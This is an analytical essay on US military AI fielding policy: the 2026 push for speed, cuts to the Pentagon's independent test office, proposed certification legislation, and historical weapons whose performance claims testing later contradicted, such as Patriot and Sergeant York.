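Hegseth's January memo states the case for haste more directly than any other official statement: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth described military AI as a race that would continue for the foreseeable future. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the main memo against Anthropic, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

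There are serious arguments for fielding a system before testing is finished. While testers work on a new defence, troops have to rely on the old one, and some may die whom the new one would have saved. An enemy that fields a crude system today can learn from using it while a more careful army is still planning its tests. Commercial models also change so quickly that a model might be out of use by the time a year-long test of it ends.

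The memo puts this into practice. Hegseth wanted troops to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made that speed a primary criterion for future purchases. The memo lists testing and certification, along with contracting and hiring rules, as possible "blockers" to be removed. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not in statute. Success is to be measured by "continuous field experimentation", with feedback from operators in days instead of years. This assumes that troops' reports are at least as useful for fixing a system as tests would have been.

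Hegseth did not estimate either risk, and which is larger depends on the case. Suppose that testing a new defence takes a month, during which two soldiers die whom the new defence would have saved. If there is a one-in-five chance that it has a hidden fault that would kill 20 people, and the test would find the fault, then skipping the test causes four deaths on average and prevents at most two. If the chance is one in 20, skipping it causes one death on average and prevents nearly two. Haste can be the right choice, but only if someone has reason to think that serious faults are rare, and that reason usually comes from earlier tests of something similar.

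The balance also differs between uses, so a single rule that speed matters more cannot be right for all of them. The memo covers a platform that gives AI models to three million military and civilian staff, most of whom could correct a bad draft before anyone relied on it. It also covers AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it), where an error may be impossible to correct.

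The department's measures may make errors harder to notice. Hegseth ordered officials to track how fast systems are deployed, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and to base future funding mainly on the last two. The memo does not require anyone to track error rates. A targeting aid that is quick and popular but often wrong could score well on usage, and its effect on missions might look good until someone checked whether the strikes had hit the right targets.

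Frequent updates add to the problem, because a new version may fail where the old one succeeded. Testers could prepare a fixed set of tasks and run every new model through it within days. For work such as summarising reports, that would fit inside the 30-day limit. A weapon that has to cope with weather, jamming and a thinking opponent needs outdoor trials, which take longer. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major programmes, but it could waive testing rules that exist only in the department's own instructions.

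## The case for an independent test before fielding

A developer usually wants to sell its product, though occasionally it has a political reason not to. The officers buying it have often promised their superiors that it will arrive by a certain date, and their careers may suffer if it is late. Supporters of independent testing conclude that someone who gains nothing from either result should judge whether the system works.

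Suppose a drone detector misses the drone in three of 20 trials, all three in strong wind. An officer who needs approval by Friday can decide that the wind spoiled those trials, and report 17 successes out of 17. An independent tester would probably count them and report 17 out of 20, because enemy drones also fly in strong wind.

Independent testers have biases too. People will blame them for passing a weapon that fails, but will rarely notice a useful weapon they delayed too long, so testers have some reason to be overcautious. Their independence is also limited if they rely on a defence secretary who wants the weapon for their staff, budget and access to the system.

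### What the Pentagon test office can stop

Congress created the Pentagon test office in 1983. Until then, the armed services had largely judged the tests of weapons they wanted to buy, and legislators suspected that they were not being shown bad results. The defence secretary cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun in 1985 after realistic tests, and it became a well-known early example of what such tests could find.

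The president appoints a civilian to direct the office, and the Senate confirms the choice. The director reports directly to the defence secretary, so officials who buy weapons cannot edit the findings first. The director also reports to Congress every year.

The director can block a major programme at one point, because its main operational test cannot begin until the director has approved the test plan in writing. The director must also report before full production, but the defence secretary can proceed despite a bad report if Congress funds it. The office's influence therefore depends heavily on who sees its reports, which the Pentagon no longer publishes.

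The law defines major programmes mainly by cost, which made sense when the riskiest new weapons were also the most expensive. AI models are cheap by comparison. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies. Even $200 million is too little to make a programme "major". A model that helps to choose targets may therefore not have to go through the office, even though a fleet of trucks costing several billion dollars does.

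The director can put smaller programmes on the office's oversight list, but has no clear duty to. In a June 2026 review, GAO asked whether Congress needs to require the office to oversee fast-track and classified programmes. Some of the office's staff told GAO they worried that the services could use the fast track, the "middle tier of acquisition", to avoid certain tests.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

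The Pentagon has a separate directive for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it rewrote in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) quotes this definition in a paper on military AI.

Under the directive, most such weapons need approval from senior officials before development starts and again before fielding. The officials must be satisfied that realistic tests have shown the weapon working as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. Testers must examine the weapon again after significant changes. Some defensive weapons are exempt, such as supervised guns that protect a crewed ship from incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

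The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve fielding. They are more senior than the people running the project and have less to lose if it fails, but they still belong to the organisation buying the weapon. The directive therefore provides a careful second review by the buyer. It also sets no minimum success rate. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

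The senior review does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. For the same reason, it generally does not cover programs that recommend targets for a person to approve. The review therefore leaves out much of what armed forces now do with AI.

In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a general instruction on operational testing, along with Manual 5000.101, which covers the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Neither the manual nor the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is a law, so the department can rewrite them without asking Congress. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons, but senators drafting legislation that month were still working from the 2023 directive.

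Britain's rules cover more than the American directive but also leave the judgement to the armed forces. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, applies to AI throughout defence, including systems that are not weapons. Each defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for ensuring that its AI work follows the rules. Parliament and the public then know whom to question after a failure, but that officer works for the organisation that wants to use the system.

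### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon test office to drop every function that was redundant or that the law did not require, and to reduce its civilian staff. GAO gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after the order:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
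| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

By January the cyber team had recovered almost all its posts, but the land warfare team had only about a quarter of its own. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives a higher figure of 126 posts before the cut, 106 of them filled, but the same figure of 30 afterward.

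Hegseth said an internal review had found functions that did not help the department deploy the best systems quickly. He expected the changes to save $300 million a year and cut "bureaucratic overhead". There was probably some waste, and GAO agrees that the reorganisation streamlined some processes.

Congress wrote the office's legal duties around expensive programmes, so oversight of cheaper and faster ones is largely optional. An order to drop work the law doesn't require therefore threatens the oversight most likely to cover new AI systems.

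The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. According to Breaking Defense, some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled them or merged them with others, and some because the office decided they no longer needed oversight, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole fall.

Although the list was shorter, each person had more work. The 2024 list had about three programmes for each post that existed in May 2025. The 2025 list had nearly six for each post in June 2025, and nearly four once the posts restored by January are counted. These figures are rough because some posts were administrative and the office also has military staff.

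GAO concluded that the cuts limit how many programmes the office can oversee and how closely it can examine each one. The officers who assess individual weapons said they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The office lacked expertise in electronic warfare, among other fields, which is worrying for autonomous weapons because an enemy will try to jam them. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the office lost some of the secure rooms where staff can handle classified information.

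The officers warned that weapons with unrecorded faults were now more likely to reach troops. They have an obvious interest in getting their colleagues back, and their prediction is not yet supported by evidence of more faults. But if the office examines fewer weapons, there will also be fewer records for checking later whether the officers were right.

### Proposals for compulsory certification

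ARI wants the check to come earlier, before the Pentagon awards a contract. It argues that by the time a system reaches troops, its designers have made most of the choices that determine whether people can oversee it properly. Under its proposal, an AI system would first have to meet standards for robustness, human oversight and explainability, among other things. The supplier would also have to provide a "model card" listing the gaps in the training data, the conditions in which testers had validated the model, its known failures and the uses for which it should not be fielded. Many AI companies already publish model cards voluntarily.

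A list of unsuitable uses would be valuable because it would give an officer planning an operation information that the developer otherwise keeps, without giving the developer a veto. But a model card written by the supplier is still a supplier's claim until somebody else checks it. Certification before the contract also covers only the version that exists at that point. The company may replace that version several times before any soldier uses it, and the early tests could hardly include the other equipment it will have to work with. Early certification could screen out bad products, but the Pentagon would still need an operational test of the version it fields.

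Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 4 June 2026. The bill would forbid the Pentagon to field a weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision until the director of the Pentagon's test office certifies it. The director would have to confirm that the weapon meets the department's reliability standards, and an independent team would attack it with jamming, false signals and other tricks. Testers would have to repeat their work after any significant software update or change in the operational environment.

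This would turn the director's opinion into a veto, a power the office does not have over even the largest conventional programmes. But the bill leaves the department to set the reliability standards, although the director would have to publish testing benchmarks within 18 months. Certification would also apply only to unsupervised weapons, so a supplier could avoid it by adding a supervisor who has two seconds to react.

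The Senate Armed Services Committee included substantial parts of Kelly's bill in its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets policy for the defence department. The draft largely follows another bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted the text. The committee still wanted the department to use autonomous weapons, and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association.

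The draft would write the senior review from Directive 3000.09 into law, so that officials could no longer drop it on their own authority. It would also require the Pentagon test office to ensure that the weapons work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough to minimise failures. The administration's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress approved both, the office would have to test a difficult new class of weapons with a third of its previous funding.

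The committee also wants an incident repository, a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's bill describes one in more detail, modelled on the systems pilots use to report safety problems. The military would have to report cases in which a system chose a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. Near misses are valuable because they are usually much more common than disasters. If a recogniser picks out an ambulance as a target 30 times and an operator stops the attack each time, the repository would contain 30 warnings that would not appear in a record of deaths, provided the operators noticed the mistakes and reported them.

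Such a record would give an error rate only if the military also recorded how often it used the system. It also begins only after fielding, so it can show that a test missed something but cannot replace the test.

In October senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would make developers with AI contracts worth $100 million or more report problems directly to the Pentagon. Vincent reports that they would have to disclose security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding that the problem is serious. The bill is mainly about security and would rely on developers to recognise and disclose faults in their own products. An independent tester could still use the reports to decide what to test.

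None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The committee approved its authorisation bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, but on 14 July the Senate failed to open debate on it in a 50 to 46 vote, where 60 votes were needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July. The close votes are weak evidence of how much support there is for testing AI, because most Democrats were objecting to the war in Iran, as Lee reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). House Republicans had also attached a disputed law on voter identification.

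Negotiators could still remove the testing rules from the authorisation bill. By 18 September the two chambers were about to negotiate a joint version, and the Senate could work from its committee's text without a full Senate vote, according to POGO (2026). On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put safeguards in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a November summary of the separate spending bill, cites the authorisation bill by its old Senate number and does not mention a final law.

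### How much delay testing causes

Hegseth and others who want faster fielding object that an independent test makes troops wait longer for what they need. This is a fair worry, but the time between a test and fielding is a poor measure of the delay the test causes, because it can include time spent fixing faults. If a two-month test finds that a radar loses track of drones in the rain, and engineers need ten months to correct the fault, the radar arrives a year late, but the test itself accounts for only two of those months. Without the test, troops would have had the radar a year earlier and would have discovered the fault during an attack in the rain.

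The case for an independent test depends partly on how much time the tester's demands add when the weapon is sound. Government auditors examined part of this question in 2015, when they reviewed the previous five years of disputes between the Pentagon's test office and the armed services. They found few significant disputes and limited increases in cost and schedule. This suggests that the office does not routinely hold up good weapons, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because the office was then dealing mostly with ships, aircraft and other equipment that changes far more slowly than AI models do.

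Cutting testing staff may also cause delay. Major programmes still need the director's approval and report, and with fewer people to do this work, each programme may wait longer. More staff and earlier access to the software would save time without lowering the standard.

Some emergencies are too urgent to wait for even a well-staffed office to finish testing. The law already lets the Pentagon put a major weapon into use before its main test ends, and the director then reports on what the testing so far has shown. A commander can decide to take the risk knowing which conditions nobody has tested. This is much better than relying on a sales demonstration, and it adds little delay.

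### What a developer would still decide

A working independent test would give a developer unsure about its model a better option than refusing outright. The developer could supply the model for testing only, disclose its known faults, and agree to sell it for a particular use if it passed. Anthropic said it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. An independent tester could have done so under such an agreement, and neither the company nor the military would have had to trust the other's opinion.

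The developer would still have to decide whether to offer the model at all, since a pass would not resolve an objection of principle. It might also reasonably decline any use beyond the tested conditions until someone had tested that use. For example, a customer might want to let a model work alone after it had passed with an operator approving each target.

Developers would also keep some responsibility for faults the testers could not find. An outside team with a few weeks and a few hundred trials may miss a rare fault that the developer's engineers have seen twice in a year. If the developer lets the model pass without disclosing that fault, it has misled both the tester and the buyer. If a later update brings the fault back, the developer may be the first to know. It would then have to warn the military and withhold the update until testers had examined it.

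As of 2026, the United States independently tests its most expensive weapons before fielding them, but such testing is patchy for the AI models its forces are adopting fastest. When no independent tester will examine a model, its developer must rely on the buyer's tests, pay for an outside test, or decline the work.

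## Claims and results in systems built before machine learning

The developer, buyer or independent tester with the final say over a new system has to decide how far to trust a performance figure that no realistic test has confirmed. Past weapons offer some evidence, because in several cases a careful check followed a confident claim. The five cases here, none of which involved machine learning, show how false claims come about and what it would have taken to catch them. They are famous because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often untested claims turn out to be false.

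### Igloo White and the Ho Chi Minh trail

During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam trucked supplies south along a network of jungle roads in Laos. From late 1967 the US Air Force tried to find the trucks with a sensor system called Igloo White. Aircraft planted some 20,000 battery-powered sensors along the roads. Some hung in the trees and picked up the sound of engines and voices, and others stuck in the ground like darts and detected vibration. Circling aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where two IBM computers matched each alarm to a place on the map. Analysts followed a convoy from sensor to sensor, worked out its speed and direction, and sent aircraft to bomb the stretch of road where they expected it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004).

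The sensors detected tens of thousands of trucks. Wind, thunder and frogs also set off false alarms, and the North Vietnamese caused more by driving animals up the trail. But the main dispute was about how many trucks the aircraft then destroyed. Seventh Air Force, the command in charge of the strikes, reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in 1969–70 and 20,000 in 1970–71.

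Few people in Washington believed these totals. Senate staff wrote in April 1971 that most US officials, even Air Force officers, discounted them by about 30 percent. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency cut the pilots' claims by 75 percent. The reported 20,000 trucks could therefore mean 14,000 or 5,000, depending on the discount used. The larger discount was also arbitrary, so the critics had no better measurement than the Air Force did.

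The Senate staff also pointed out that the Air Force claimed far more trucks in a year than the US embassy believed North Vietnam possessed. A country can, however, lose more trucks in a year than it owns on any one day if its allies keep replacing them. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, later found that North Vietnam imported roughly as many trucks as the Air Force claimed. Mark thought this showed that the claims were not absurd, but did not think it proved them.

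Pilots' counts of destroyed trucks were already a problem before the sensors could have had much effect. In November 1967, the month the relay aircraft began flying, pilots reported 531 trucks destroyed in Laos. Ambassador Sullivan cabled that, at that rate, North Vietnam would have no trucks left for the trail by the end of the year, according to the CIA's *Comments on Ambassador Sullivan's Cable on Air Operation in Laos, November 1967*. The Air Force claimed 6,000 more in the following dry season.

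Two of the four questions about a performance figure have good answers here, because the attacks took place in a real war and there were thousands of them. But the command that ordered the strikes also counted the results, and its definition of success was loose. "Destroyed or damaged" covered both a burnt-out wreck and a truck that drove away with a torn canvas, and pilots could hit the second truck again the next week and count it twice. The published totals also include trucks that aircrews found without help from the ground sensors, so nobody can use those totals to work out how much Igloo White contributed.

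The military also had no independent way to check how many trucks were getting through. In a wartime report, Project CHECO, an Air Force history programme, called Igloo White the "prime source" for estimates of enemy supply movements. Igloo White could not detect traffic on roads without sensors, and North Vietnam was building a mile or two of new road a day. In 1972 its tanks appeared in South Vietnam after travelling the whole trail undetected.

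### The Sergeant York gun

The US Army wanted an anti-aircraft gun that could keep up with its tanks and protect them from helicopters. The Sergeant York put two 40 mm guns, a radar and a computer on an existing tank chassis. The radar located aircraft and the computer aimed the guns. The Army planned to buy 614 Sergeant Yorks for about $4 billion, according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986).

To field the gun quickly, the Army postponed most of the realistic testing until after production had begun. Its managers thought this was safe because the main parts had already worked in other weapons. But the parts had not worked together, and combining them proved much harder than expected. The Army had also negotiated fixed prices for the first three years of production, provided it placed each order by a set date. This kept costs down, but an official who waited for test results might lose a good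 price. When GAO urged caution, the Department of Defense replied that the technical risks did not justify a delay.

The maker, Ford Aerospace, had guaranteed that the gun would meet its specifications, but the guarantee did not cover performance in battle. In a six-month developmental test that ended in May 1985, the gun met 141 of the 163 specifications tested, or 87 percent. That figure counts every specification equally, whether it is for a minor part or a vital one. The system that powered and moved the gun was supposed to run for 260 hours between failures but ran for only 36.

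The Army first tested the Sergeant York in a realistic battlefield setting between April and June 1985, when the gun was in its fourth year of production. It staged half-hour simulated battles and compared the losses of forces defended by the Sergeant York with those of forces defended by the older Vulcan gun. To pass, the new gun had to cut losses by at least 27 percent. Helicopters could stay out of its range and still fire on the troops it was protecting. The gun was ready for use no more than 64 percent of the time, excluding time spent waiting for supplies and paperwork, against a requirement of 90 percent. With those delays included, the Army's test agency estimated 33 percent.

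Four groups of officials then evaluated these trials:

| Evaluator | How it used the results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Army experimentation centre | Gave most weight to over 1,200 chances to engage an aircraft | Ineffective |
| Army test agency | Used the trials, minus those where it judged the aircraft no threat | Met the criteria, though the criteria had limitations |
| Office of the Army secretary | Used the trials | Significantly better than the Vulcan |
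| Pentagon test office | Reviewed the same data as the Army | Marginal improvement; ineffective and unsuitable for combat |

The Army's evaluators worried that 51 valid trials were too few. Counting the 1,200 chances to fire instead gives a larger sample, but they were not independent because they all came from the same few dozen battles. Dropping battles after they were fought, as the test agency did, is even riskier. The Department of Defense defended the Army by saying that its three evaluations were stages of one process and that the last had more and better data. Even so, each Army verdict was more favourable than the one before, and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, accepted the test office's verdict instead.

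Two stories about the gun are better known than any of these figures. *Shooting Down a Loser*, a Los Angeles Times editorial, cited congressional investigators for the story that the gun's sensors, programmed to look for spinning helicopter blades, had picked out the exhaust fan of a field latrine. Defense Media Network describes a demonstration at which a gun swung toward an audience of congressmen, several of whom suffered minor injuries as they ran for cover. Either story may be true, but GAO's account of the tests mentions neither. It does record the hazard that no sound warned the driver when the turret was about to turn.

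Weinberger cancelled the gun in August 1985, after the Army had received 64. Time reported that the final tests cost $54 million, about 3 percent as much as the $1.8 billion already paid for the guns. The Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986) gives a lower figure, $1.2 billion, for spending up to the cancellation. It also reports that the Army could have finished 263 guns for another $200 million, close to the cost of ending the contracts. The Pentagon had no cheap choice by then, but it would still have had one if it had run a smaller version of the same test before the first production order in May 1982.

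### Patriot in the Gulf War

The Army designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to stop short-range ballistic missiles. In early 1991 Iraq fired modified Soviet Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot crews engaged about 44 of them. A small radar in the Patriot interceptor's nose detects the incoming missile and sets off a charge that throws out metal pellets, so the interceptor can destroy its target without hitting it. The pellets are likely to destroy the warhead only if the charge explodes within about five to ten metres of it. The two missiles approach each other at more than three kilometres a second, so an explosion three thousandths of a second late is about ten metres out of place.

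Patriot had a perfect record against missiles in engineering tests before the Gulf War, according to Army figures that Hildreth (1992) cites in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a study for Congress. But Iraq's Scuds travelled at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, faster than the 5,200 to 5,900 of the Soviet missiles Patriot was designed to stop, as Davis (1992), a GAO director, told Congress in *Operation Desert Storm*. Iraqi engineers had also lengthened the missile to carry more fuel, and it tended to break up as it fell, leaving the warhead among pieces of debris. At least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots launched in the war were fired at debris or false targets, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (1992).

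US leaders first claimed a nearly perfect record for the Patriot missile in the Gulf War. General Norman Schwarzkopf put it at 33 out of 33, and President George H. W. Bush at 41 out of 42 (Time, *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*). *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) traces the official success rate from 96 percent in March 1991 to 69 percent that May and 59 percent in April 1992. The successes included some Scuds that the Army thought Patriot had diverted without destroying the warhead. The Army claimed that Patriot had destroyed 52 percent of the warheads, but was highly confident that it had destroyed only 25 percent.

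The wartime figures for Patriot's success against Scuds came partly from the system's own display. When a Patriot exploded where the computer had predicted the Scud would be, the computer recorded a "probable kill". But the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the pellets were likely to be effective, and the computer would still record a kill. Crews under attack saw a flash in the sky and a symbol on the screen, and reasonably took these for a hit.

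After the war the Army looked for better evidence and found little. Most Patriot units had run without data recorders, apparently because of worries that they might cause malfunctions, so the Army relied heavily on evidence of damage on the ground. One of its main sources was a laboratory report that assumed Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless somebody found damage from it. For Saudi Arabia, the report depended on one engineer, who spent 24 days there and often reached craters after local people had filled them in. The report covered about a third of the Saudi engagements. Another main source was a spreadsheet compiled largely from telephone calls. Its supporting notes included cases where Patriot operators reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched.

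Assuming that an intercept succeeded because nobody reported damage can inflate the success rate. Suppose crews engage 40 Scuds and miss every one, but ten land in the desert, where nobody looks, and six of the others are duds. A scorer who counts every Scud without a reported explosion as a success will report 16 successes, or 40 percent. Hildreth found that in about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills, the warhead could have been heading for open or thinly populated country. One observer also told Hildreth that some Scuds carried only concrete.

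The Army then revised its study, and GAO reviewed the roughly 11 engagements in which the Army was most confident that Patriot had destroyed the warhead. It found strong evidence in about four, such as a recovered Scud with holes made by Patriot fragments, or radar records of debris after the explosion. Those four are 9 percent of the 44 engagements, the figure critics often quote. In the other seven (16 percent), the evidence showed at best that a Patriot had come close. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) concluded that the data needed to determine how well Patriot had performed did not exist. The 9 percent is therefore the share of engagements with strong evidence of success, and the true success rate could have been higher or lower.

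Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought that television crews had recorded evidence the Army had not. Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, used news footage of the interception attempts. A television camera took 30 pictures a second, and a Scud moved about 70 metres between pictures. The fireball from an exploding Patriot stayed almost still, so it marked where the explosion had happened. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss if, in the first picture showing the fireball, the Scud was at least about three times as far from it as the Scud moved between pictures, because it could not have travelled that far since the explosion. In one attempt over Riyadh on 26 January, the Scud was about nine times as far away, which suggests a miss of roughly 630 metres. In 33 attempts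 against 18 Scuds, they found no unambiguous case of a destroyed warhead.

GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) rejected the method. Experts told GAO's auditors that the footage did not show depth and might mix different engagements, and that cameras on missile ranges take 120 to 250 pictures a second. GAO did no technical analysis of the videos itself. The frame rate would be a good objection if Lewis and Postol had been trying to tell a miss of 10 metres from one of 50, but most of the misses they reported were much larger.

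The American Physical Society set up a panel, Sullivan and colleagues, to examine the dispute. The panel found the objections largely unconvincing and said the Army should have used the videos. It did not produce its own success rate because it could not see the classified details of the Army's scoring. Defenders of Patriot answered in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* that the critics' definition of success made failure almost certain. They added that the dispute had almost no significance after two major upgrades since the war. Because of those upgrades, the 1991 results are poor evidence either for or against today's Patriot.

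Israeli evidence is consistent with the videos. Moshe Arens, the wartime defence minister, and Dan Shomron, the chief of staff, later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. Charles Zraket, a former defence-research executive, replied to such evidence that so many warheads would have caused far more destruction if nothing had stopped them. But some Scuds that no Patriot engaged also broke up and landed as duds, so the damage could have been light even if Patriot had failed. Most of the attempted interceptions probably did fail, though nobody can reliably say how many.

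The Army's figures came from combat, but they covered only about 44 engagements, few of which left good records. It was also hard for the evaluators to be neutral, because they worked for the Patriot office, related Army offices, or Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor. By April 1992 the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for its part in the analysis.

Patriot's failures also caused casualties. On 25 January three Patriots fell back onto Tel Aviv and exploded, two of them in residential areas. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) cites an Israeli newspaper report that one person was killed and 44 were wounded. The Army blamed Scuds, but an Israeli defence spokesman acknowledged that Patriots had done the damage. The worst loss of the campaign, 28 American soldiers killed at Dhahran, followed a timing error in Patriot's software, as Ding recounts in *Machine Failing*.

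Hildreth wrote that the reputation Patriot gained from the early claims had helped to justify bigger budgets for missile defence, and the House committee warned that commanders might put troops at risk by relying on it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) still quotes the Army's account of a successful first interception in January 1991 and does not mention the dispute.

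### TRW's decoy software

An interceptor that attacks a missile in space has to tell the warhead from any decoys. With no air to slow it down, a light balloon travels like a heavy warhead. In the 1990s the company TRW, working for Boeing, wrote software to distinguish warheads from decoys by their signals on a heat-detecting sensor. In a June 1997 test that did not attempt an interception, the sensor flew past a mock warhead and several decoys, and TRW then ran its software on the recorded signals.

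According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), Boeing and TRW reported that the 1997 test flight had achieved its primary objectives, with some abnormalities in the sensor. Its cooling had in fact failed, and the sensor often detected targets where there were none. GAO found that the sensor could not distinguish the warhead from the decoys, and that the Pentagon, both contractors and a review team from MIT had exaggerated the test's success, as Fox News reported in *GAO: 1997 Missile Defense Test Was Flawed*.

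Nira Schwartz, an engineer whom TRW had fired, sued the company, alleging among other things that it had faked work to promote its product. The Justice Department decided not to join her lawsuit, and GAO later found no fraud. GAO said the contractors' reports, taken together, did tell the Pentagon about the results and the system's limitations, but it criticised their vague and favourable wording, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*.

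A supplier can mislead a buyer without stating anything false. A test flight whose main purpose is to collect data can meet its objectives even if the software cannot use the data, and an official who reads only the summary will learn that the test succeeded. TRW also left part of the flight's data out of its analysis, although in a real attack the interceptor would have to use whatever data its sensor collected.

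The 1997 result is therefore weak on all four questions. It came from one flight, the sensor was faulty, the contractors analysed the data, and meeting the "objectives" did not mean picking the right target. Oversight did not make up for these weaknesses. The Pentagon's project office relied on Boeing to supervise TRW, although Boeing also had an interest in a good result. The MIT team used data that TRW had already processed, so the team could check TRW's reasoning but not its choice of data.

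The Pentagon and the contractors called the 2002 findings irrelevant because the Pentagon had since chosen a different design. The error probably did little harm, because Boeing had picked Raytheon in 1998 to build the interceptor's final stage. If the Pentagon had chosen TRW's software, the same reports would have been part of the case for relying on it.

### The fake bomb detectors

The ADE 651 and the GT200 were plastic handles with a swivelling metal antenna. Their British sellers said the antenna would point toward explosives, even at long range and through walls. Neither device contained anything that could detect explosives. The antenna swung when the operator tilted the handle, often without noticing. Iraqi forces spent tens of millions of dollars on thousands of ADE 651s and used them at checkpoints instead of searching vehicles properly. Thai forces bought hundreds of GT200s and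 used them against insurgents in the south of the country.

Some officers sincerely believed that the devices worked. Car bombs are so rare that even a useless detector is right about nearly every car. When the antenna points at a car, soldiers search that car thoroughly and sometimes find a weapon. They remember the find but seldom learn how many weapons random searches would have found. When a bomb gets through, they can blame the operator rather than the device.

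In February 2010 Thai scientists ran a blind test of the GT200, in which operators used the device to identify which of four boxes held an explosive. They were right in 4 of 20 attempts. Somebody guessing would be right 5 times on average, and would get at least 4 right about three-quarters of the time. Twenty attempts are too few to tell a good detector from an excellent one, but they are enough to disprove the maker's claim that the device nearly always works. If the GT200 had been right 90 percent of the time, a score as low as 4 would have been practically impossible.

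British courts convicted the sellers of both devices of fraud in 2013. By then, bombings had killed people in Iraq after cars carrying explosives passed checkpoints equipped with the ADE 651. Iraqi forces kept using it at some checkpoints until 2016.

### Where the errors came from

The bomb detectors were the only case that depended on an outright lie by the supplier. TRW's reports were accurate as a whole but flattering in tone. In the other three cases, the armed forces produced or approved the misleading figures, though Raytheon helped with the Patriot figures.

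| System | What counted as success | Who kept the score | A cheap check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igloo White | A report of a destroyed or damaged truck | The command running the strikes | Let crews fire at empty trucks on a range and inspect the trucks afterwards |
| Sergeant York | Specifications met, then fewer losses in mock battles | The maker and the Army, then the Pentagon test office | None that would replace the $54 million test |
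| Patriot | No damage found on the ground | The Army, with Raytheon | Fit data recorders before the war |
| TRW software | The flight's objectives | Boeing and TRW | Give outsiders the raw recordings and ask them to find the warhead |
| Bomb detectors | Finds at checkpoints | Sellers and users | Hide explosives in boxes 20 times |

The bomb detectors were the only case that a cheap blind test would have settled. Such a test would have helped with TRW's software, since the recordings already existed and an outside team could have run the program on them without knowing which object was the warhead. But the recordings came from a single flight, so a correct answer might have been luck. For Igloo White, tests on a range could have shown how often crews mistook a damaged truck for a destroyed one, and analysts could then have used that rate to correct the totals instead of an arbitrary discount.

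Patriot is the strongest evidence that testing is not enough. It had passed its tests, but they did not reproduce an Iraqi missile breaking up at higher speed, and a blind test with the usual targets would have had the same flaw. Recorders would not have prevented the misses, but they could have revealed them in the first week, while crews could still change their methods. Israeli forces attached recorders to a few units, but only late in the war.

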